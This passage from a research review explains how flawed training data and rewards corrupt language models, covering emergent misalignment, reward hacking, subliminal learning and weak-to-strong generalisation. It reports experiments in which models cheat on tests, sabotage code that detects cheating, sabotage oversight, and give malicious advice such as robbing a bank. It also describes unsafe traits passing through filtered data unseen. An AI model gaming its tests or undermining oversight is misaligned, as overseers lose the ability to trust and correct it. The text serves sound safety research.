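Developers can limit how far the model drifts, combine several reward models, or collect labels on the trained model's new replies. The simplest method is to penalize drift, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty could prevent the fall after the peak but did not raise the peak. The penalty also raised the reward model's own score, which made the overestimate worse. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

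The example of the agreeable replies shows why a penalty can't remove a bias. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 would lower the share of agreeable replies from 88% to 55%, the rate at which the raters preferred them. But it would weaken the effect of real differences in quality just as much.

Combining reward models works better against random error than against a flaw they all share. If four models score each reply and their errors are independent, averaging the scores cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. In the best-of-n example without the flaw, this would raise the share of the winner's score that is real quality from 50% to 80%, and the quality of the winner of 1,000 replies from 2.3 to 2.9. But if all four models share the rare flaw, the dangerous reply still wins 63% of the time, and the winner's average quality is −0.8. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such ensembles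 reduced over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper whose title states that they do not eliminate it.

Hahm and colleagues tried a related method, WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. The bias they had built in still reached 100% under reinforcement learning. Two other methods, InfoRM and RRM, are designed to keep irrelevant features out of the reward. They held the bias to at most 59% and 67%, but the trained models' replies also improved less, beating the starting model's in 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% with WARM.

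Fresh labels address the problem more directly, because they cover the kinds of reply that the model has started to write. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that spreading the same total distance over k rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. They did not measure this gain. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and retraining the reward model would not help with the random error already included in α.

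Hahm and colleagues measured the effect of fresh labels by adding replies to 2,560 new prompts in each round. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth. By then, both replies mentioned AI in most of the new pairs, so the labels no longer favoured the word. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

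New labels help only if the person or model giving them can see the fault. OpenAI's thumbs-up data was fresh human feedback on ChatGPT's replies, and it probably made the sycophancy worse. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, hurried evaluators will make more mistakes in the second round of labelling than in the first.

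## How errors spread to other tasks and to later models

Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can make a model give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. A model can also pass its faults on to a later model trained on text it writes, sometimes when no one can find anything wrong with that text.

### From insecure code to robbing a bank

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the replies did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned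 answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions chosen in advance, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

Two control datasets help explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code therefore seems to cause the most misalignment when the reply harms a user who doesn't expect it.

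Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than absurdly wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

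Their explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to write in the voice of many characters, some of them malicious. Making a malicious character more likely lowers the training loss on bad car advice, but that character also gives bad answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature of GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

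### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were wrong and the misalignment score was still zero.

Ordinary questions can miss a problem that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. They then asked the models the usual questions, both alone and with an instruction to put the answer in a Python template. In another experiment, the training data mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison.

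| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with cues from the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

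Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment when the template was present. The helpful conversations contained no such code, so they did little to change the model's behavior in a programming context, just as clean text without a backdoor's trigger does little to change how a model responds to that trigger. Some misalignment remained with the template even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

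The effect of bad examples depends on which ones are used as well as how many. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced a rate of 20%.

### When a model learns to cheat

Errors can come from faulty tests as well as bad demonstrations, because a model can learn to cheat on the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether such a habit spreads. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew could be exploited. One trick was to end a program early so that the test counted it as a success.

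Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. In 12% of attempts at one task, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. The researchers tested several remedies:

- Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- More varied safety training worked better than the standard kind, which had left the model misaligned on agent tasks.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time.

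The last method, inoculation prompting, probably works for the same reason as the control dataset in which users asked for insecure code: if the prompt permits cheating, a model can cheat without taking on a malicious character. But the protection is limited. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them.

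MacDiarmid and colleagues chose exploitable tasks and gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, so their study doesn't show how often normal training leads to this result. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment.

### A safety dataset with 3% bad examples

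Suppose a developer has 100,000 safety demonstrations, and 3,000 of them help the user do something harmful. Going by the percentages in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model would probably pass a test of ordinary questions. But 5% of their dataset was 300 examples, a tenth of this developer's 3,000 harmful ones. They kept the size of the dataset fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether the share or the number of bad examples matters. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, it was mainly the number that mattered.

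If the 3,000 examples all help someone track a partner's phone, the other 97,000 may do little to correct them. The model could then give bad advice in any conversation about a jealous partner, including on matters the bad examples don't cover. To check for this, the developer could reword ordinary test questions to resemble the suspect examples.

None of these experiments shows that accidental labelling errors make a model malicious. The researchers filled their datasets with one kind of deliberately bad reply, but real errors also include needless refusals and harmless requests marked as dangerous. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned from the start.

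Training on clean data afterwards can reduce the damage but may not remove it. Wang and colleagues cut their insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a similar model in Dubiński and colleagues' study gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but still gave them 0.4% of the time with the Python template. A good score after such training therefore does not prove that the earlier examples no longer have any effect.

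### Training on a model's own output

Errors can also build up from one model to the next. In the simplest case, which involves no language, we draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from that one, and repeat.

The fit measures how far the numbers lie from their own average instead of the true average. The two averages differ by chance, and the expected square of the difference is σ²/n. The fitted variance is too small by that amount:

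expected variance after one round = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after k rounds it is σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original. A few runs with unusually large variances raise this average, and in half of all runs, less than about 13% remains.

Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the average. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the average stays the same, only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out. The equivalent in a language model would be losing coverage of unusual dialects, rare diseases or uncommon kinds of harm while ordinary text still looks fine.

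Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this process, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on real text, then fine-tuned each new version on text written by the previous one. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original data in every round, quality fell only slightly.

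Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually throw away their old data. Errors grew when they replaced the data with each generation's output, but stayed bounded when they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. This held for small language models and for models of images and molecules.

The normal distribution shows why. If each round adds n new numbers to the pile, the newest batch is only 1/k of the data in round k, so it moves the average only 1/k as far. The loss of variance depends on the square of that movement, so round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(n × k²). For n = 100, the expected variance is as follows.

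| Rounds | Replacing the data | Adding to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

The web is closer to the second case, because old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. The kind of collapse described in *Nature* is therefore unlikely for a developer who keeps human text in the training data, but it is a risk for one who repeatedly trains a model only on its own replies.

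Accumulation works less well against a systematic error. Suppose each generation of a judge model is more lenient than its training labels by a fixed amount b. If every generation learns only from the previous one's labels, the average label has shifted by 100b after 100 rounds. If every generation instead learns from all earlier labels, starting with a human batch the same size as each later one, the average shifts by only about 4b over those rounds, but it keeps growing.

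### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can pass a trait to another model through text that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never received the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, one student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Misalignment could also spread this way.

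The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same parameters, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from that common starting point by a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. A student that starts from the same point and trains to match those outputs, using squared error, takes a first step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

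Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so a small step moves the student either toward the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about (*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, 2026). A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so its step could just as well move it away from the teacher's change. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't establish whether the student moves far enough for anyone to notice.

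In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift. In a conversation about animals, the same shift makes "cat" a more likely answer. Undoing the student's change along this direction removed more than half of its added preference for cats. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't lead it to the same shift.

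Transfer between different models happens but is usually weak. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it substantially weaker than transfer within one model. A related method, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers, can affect unrelated models more strongly, probably because traces of the preference remain in the wording. Developers who have a model rewrite its own replies and then train on them are more exposed to subliminal learning than those who buy data from another company's model. But if raters paste in chatbot answers, a developer may not know which model wrote the data.

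### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the model's large tables of parameters fixed and adds to each the product of two thin, trainable tables, whose shorter side is called the rank. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536.

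In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 examples at different LoRA ranks. Transfer was weak at very low and high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

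Nief and colleagues also called the effect fragile because it weakened when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with the model's default instructions in every training prompt. At rank 32, the student named a wolf 50.4% of the time when the test prompts included those instructions, but only 12.9% when they didn't. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

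Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate, or step size, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, the rank-1 student named a cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned one.

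Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference strongly once Feng and colleagues used 500,000 different examples. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect. They suggest that a student model can memorise a small set of examples, but that with a large set it is simpler to learn the shift that produced them. LoRA and penalties on large parameter changes also favour simple solutions, and both strengthened the transfer.

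This is good evidence that subliminal learning does not require LoRA. It's weaker evidence about how often the effect occurs, because Feng and colleagues report each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. They also tested the students with the same default instructions used in training, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding that changing the instructions can hide the trait.

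Researchers also disagree about whether limiting a student's changes helps. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions reduced transfer, especially when the penalty was strongest early in training. Feng and colleagues' penalties increased transfer, possibly because they mostly applied to the parameters instead of the predictions and did not follow that schedule.

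### Acquiring a different trait from the teacher's

Testing a student for the teacher's own trait may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong gave teachers preferences for different colours, animals and cities, 30 of each. They then measured how much the probability of each possible answer rose in the students. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer's probability rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. The two answers were often closely related. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald mainly made its student more likely to answer "green".

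After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured vermilion, a student was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to answer "vermilion", but about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and 54,000 times as likely to answer "red". Such large multiples are possible only because the starting probabilities were tiny, so they don't show how often the student gives each answer. Every student in the study started from the same model as its teacher.

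A student model can pick up the subject of its teacher's preference without reliably picking up whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers told to love cats and from teachers told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the students of cat-loving teachers named a cat 42% of the time and those of cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. With the colour crimson, though, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

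If safety traits behave like colours, a teacher model that flatters users might produce a student model that gives in too easily to pressure instead, and testing the student only for flattery would miss this. None of these studies tested that case.

### Why reading the examples is not enough

A reviewer who reads one list of numbers at a time will find almost no evidence of a teacher model's preferences. Suppose 87 makes up 1.0% of the numbers from an ordinary model and 1.1% of those from an owl-loving teacher. In a list of ten numbers, 87 appears at least once 9.6% of the time for the ordinary model and 10.5% for the teacher, so no single list looks suspicious. Over 10,000 lists, the teacher uses 87 about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference about three times as large as chance would normally produce. To notice it, the reviewer needs the whole dataset and a matching one from an ordinary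 model.

Removing suspicious examples may not help either, since each contributes only a little to the trait that gets passed on. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each part of the training data contributes to a trait. Training on the parts ranked least influential sometimes transferred the trait as strongly as training on a random selection.

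Filtering may even help an unsafe habit spread. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined records of agents' actions after a filter had removed visible signs of such a habit. The remaining actions were, if anything, more cautious than those of an ordinary model, yet student models trained on them still acquired the habit. The paper raises the possibility that the habit affects which records survive the filter. The selection as a whole would then carry information about the teacher model, even though each record was harmless.

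A more direct check is to train a control student on the same kind of data from an ordinary model and compare the two students' behaviour. The control is needed because fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no special preference can also change how often a student names a particular animal. But the comparison finds only traits that someone thinks to test for, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that a developer usually doesn't know what an unwanted trait might be. To avoid having to guess the trait, Amjith and colleagues examined the student's LoRA parameters to see which words the training had made more likely. This identified nearly every student's trait, but they tested only traits that a single word can name, such as cats and purple.

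## Whether a strong model can outdo the weak labels it learns from

A student model sometimes becomes more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. If it worked reliably for safety labels, a developer could have a small classifier or a hurried person label requests and still get a large model that judges them well. It might also help later, when people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check.

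### Measuring what the student recovers

The standard experiment compares three models. A small model first learns a task from correct labels, such as spotting harmful requests, and then labels a fresh set of examples. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on those weak labels. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score is called the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

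PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 10/20, or one half. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

PGR is a poor guide to accuracy. The student in this example is still wrong on three requests in ten, only a quarter fewer than its supervisor. If the ceiling were 62%, a rise from 60% to 61% would also give a PGR of one half.

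### Good results on quizzes, poor ones on preferences

The idea comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The paper tested the models on 22 language tasks with right and wrong answers, on chess puzzles, and on the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

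| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | rose |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | fell |
| ChatGPT preferences | about 10%, almost never over 20% | stayed low |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but they gained least on preference data, which is the closest of the three settings to safety labelling. Burns and colleagues don't settle why. One possible reason is that the "correct" labels in that dataset were raters' choices. A model can't learn what one company's raters preferred from its pretraining text, as it can the answer to a science question.

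Different methods helped with different tasks. For chess, it worked better to train a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labelled its data. For language tasks, the best method was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α is usually one half. Suppose the supervisor gives a request a 70% chance of being harmful and the student gives it 10%. The student's answer rounds to 0, so the target is 35%, and training no longer pushes the student toward calling the request harmful. The method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. But it makes a student more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small.

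On the preference data, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which reply the raters had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment raised PGR to 30–40%, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment, so a developer with only weak labels couldn't do the same.

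### Why a student doesn't copy everything

A large pretrained model may already represent the difference between a worried partner and a stalker. If so, it mainly has to learn from the weak labels which distinction the developer cares about, and rough labels can be enough for that. The mistakes in those labels may be harder to learn because they come from the quirks of a smaller model. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, larger students reproduced their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although all were trained to match the supervisors' labels.

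Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call the difference between the trained student's answers and the weak labels the misfit, and prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where each quantity is an average squared difference. To see why, picture every possible way of scoring requests as a point in space. The student can reach only the points on a flat floor. The correct scores are somewhere on the floor, and the weak labels hang above it. Training moves the student to the nearest point it can reach, directly below the weak labels. The labels, the student and the correct scores then form a right-angled triangle, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the student's error is 9.

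The student removes the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot express and copies the rest. Suppose a labeller wrongly approves every phone-tracking request. If the student's internal features can single out those requests, it learns to approve them all too. A more capable student may be better at singling them out, so capability alone does not protect against this kind of error.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The set of solutions open to the student must be convex, meaning that any blend of two solutions is also in the set. This holds if training changes only the model's last layer, but generally not if it changes the whole network. The set must also contain the correct solution, and there must be enough weak labels to find the best fit, although Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version without the last two conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong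 Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the kind of loss developers use for classifiers.

Without those assumptions, disagreeing with the supervisor may do harm. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a limit that needs no convexity:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

With the same figures, this is (5 + 4)², or 81. The student's error could therefore be well above the supervisor's 25 if the misfit consists of new mistakes. A developer can measure the misfit without correct labels, but can't tell from it whether the student has improved.

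### What pretraining contributes

If a student beats its supervisor by drawing on what it learned in pretraining, a student with very little pretraining should not beat its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with checkpoints from many points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models with about 1 billion parameters supplied weak labels for Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and for a set of harmlessness comparisons. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, did not beat their supervisor. Later students did, and their accuracy then levelled off.

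They also analysed a simplified model in which learning a concept means finding the right direction in a space with many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the right one, and the proof shows that training from there makes no progress even with correct labels. Pretraining supplies a better start. In the three cases they calculated, the proof guarantees success only if the start is within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the case, but in simulations a start about 50 degrees away could be close enough. From a close enough start, the student's error falls to a floor set partly by the supervisor's systematic error. In the simulations, training for much longer slowly brought the student back toward the supervisor's level.

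The simplified model uses a basic statistical method in place of pretraining, so its angles don't carry over to language models. The experiment with real models is better evidence, though part of the result was predictable because Yao and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of each frozen model, which can't find a concept that the model doesn't yet represent. They acknowledge other theoretical work in which a student outdoes its supervisor without pretraining, and argue only that pretraining is what makes this reliable in language models.

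### When the student learns the labeller's mistakes

A student with unlimited weak labels and no limits on how training could change it would copy its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues began to see this within a single pass through the data. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy measured against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping when that accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

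Agreement between the student and the supervisor also shows copying. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 examples and the student gives the same answer on 80. They can agree on at most 70 correct answers, so the student must have copied at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that, after ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly by making students copy fewer mistakes.

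A student model that copies errors in its weak labels may still have learned something useful. On some of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity with correct labels was right 72% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first raised this to 78%, not far below the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on weak labels and then on a few correct ones works well.

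Direct tests on safety are few and small. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2024), Ye, Xiao and Hui had the small version of GPT-2 label prompts as safe or unsafe and trained the medium version on the labels. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling model 86.3%, so the student closed 18% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling (a PGR of 0.18). When several supervisors voted on each label, the student's score rose to 75.4%, but PGR fell slightly because the supervisors had improved too.

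A second test measured how toxic the models' own writing was. The average score fell from 0.259 for the weak model to 0.222 for the student, with a ceiling of 0.200. The student therefore closed about 63% of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. Ye and colleagues print 0.373, which is the share that remained. These models are tiny by current standards. The safety test may also have been too easy, because the unsafe prompts came from two benchmarks and ChatGPT wrote safe ones to fill out the set. A model could partly sort them by style, as the 640-pixel rule sorted images in MSSBench.

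Average accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the strong model is when it is wrong. Osooli and colleagues trained weak models on human preference labels, had them relabel other pairs, and trained stronger models on those new labels. They then counted the strong models' mistakes where the strong model was at least moderately confident but the weak one was unsure. For example, the strong model might give the worse reply an 80% chance of being better while the weak model gives it 55%. They call these mistakes "blind-spot deception", though the term doesn't imply intent.

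Such cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the strong model's mistakes, depending on the dataset and training method. The highest figure came from data collected for *Safe RLHF*, with both models trained by reinforcement learning, the weak one on human feedback and the strong one on the weak model's labels. The same training methods produced only 7.3% on Anthropic's data.

The researchers suggest monitoring how widely a strong model's confidence varies, since this was the best predictor of the problem across their eight settings. The link comes partly from how they define the problem. A wrong answer counts only if the model gives the better reply less than a 25% chance, which hardly ever happens when all of a model's scores lie near 50%. They also didn't compare the strong models with copies trained on human labels, so it is unknown how many of the confident mistakes came from the weak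 labels.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data that it learned from. But safety labellers often face unfamiliar data, because users and attackers keep finding new kinds of request. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs damaged in 19 ways. For 11 of these, the student did worse than its supervisor.

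The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains on the examples that all the supervisors label alike. It then trains on all the examples, using a weighted average of the supervisors' labels as the target. During this stage, it shifts weight towards supervisors whose labels fit its own predictions. In most cases, the supervisor with the highest weight was the most accurate, even though the student had no ground-truth labels.

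In the test closest to safety, the supervisors learned from helpfulness comparisons and then labelled harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o judged the finished models' replies. The last row gives the share of replies it preferred, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Task | Supervisor | Ordinary student | Average of three supervisors | RAVEN, three supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals photographed by cameras in new places | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
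| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Harmlessness, after learning helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN achieves a performance gap recovered (PGR) more than 30% higher, in relative terms, than the alternatives, but on harmlessness it beat a plain average of the supervisors by 1.3 percentage points.

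RAVEN can't correct a mistake that all its supervisors make. If they all label phone-tracking requests as safe, those requests count as easy examples and the student trains on them first. Each supervisor also has one weight for the whole dataset, so a supervisor that is good overall keeps its influence on the one subject it gets wrong. The researchers tried giving each supervisor a separate weight for every example, but that worked less well. Most of the supervisors in the experiments differed only in their random starting parameters, so they were probably more alike than a group of people would be.

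### Ignoring the supervisor when the student knows better

Another approach is to use weak labels only for questions the strong model can't reliably answer itself. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Lang, Huang and Li of Alibaba trained a strong model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using its right and wrong attempts at questions from another dataset with known answers. For each new question, the model trains on its own answer if it predicts at least about an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

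In this test, GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters.

| Accuracy | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Common-sense reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary student | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Selective training | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

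Selective training did best on all three tasks, but on two of them it recovered at most slightly more than a third of the gap. On the yes-or-no questions, the confidence loss left the student worse than GPT-2, which shows that reinforcing a student's initial predictions can hurt when they are poor. The comparison with the confidence loss slightly favors selective training, which also learned from correct answers in another dataset.

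It is unclear whether this would work for safety. A science question has an answer that the model may already know, but whether to tell a self-described nurse the lethal dose of a drug depends partly on the developer's policy. A model can be confident in its own view without knowing that policy.

### Training with no outside labels

If a pretrained model already understands a concept, it may not need a supervisor at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole dataset by looking for the set of labels that fits together best. They call the method internal coherence maximisation, or ICM, and it gives each complete set of labels a score:

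score = α × Σ log P(label i | example i and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives the labels. Suppose 100 replies are labelled true or false. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.6, the sum is −51. If the labels follow a pattern the model recognises and each gets 0.9, the sum is −10.5. But the labels would also be easy to predict if every reply were called true, and at 0.99 each the sum would be −1. The second part of the score prevents this by penalising contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem correct, or preferring reply A to B and also B to A.

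Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if it falls, to avoid getting stuck early. It can relabel an example later.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models. It matched training on correct labels for mathematics and common misconceptions, and beat training on human labels for comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Those human labels came from one person per pair, while the test used the majority view of four people, so the result shows that coherent labels can be better than single crowdworkers' labels, but not that they are better than careful ones.

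Another test asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people averaged 60% on a sample of 100 pairs, while ICM reached about 80%, the same score as training on correct labels. ICM therefore brought out an ability that human labels would have hidden.

The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 preference pairs and trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with the resulting reward model. Compared with a version trained on the company's usual human labels, this version scored about the same on average, higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding. This is the most realistic test of the method, although the scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus rather than from people.

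ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers invented someone who likes poems about the sun and marked every poem containing the word "sun" as the better of its pair. ICM couldn't find this preference because nothing in the model's general idea of a good poem points to it. Many safety rules are partly like this. A model may well find a coherent idea of harm in its pretraining, but somebody has to supply a developer's decision about how much to tell a teenager about drugs, because the model can't find that there.

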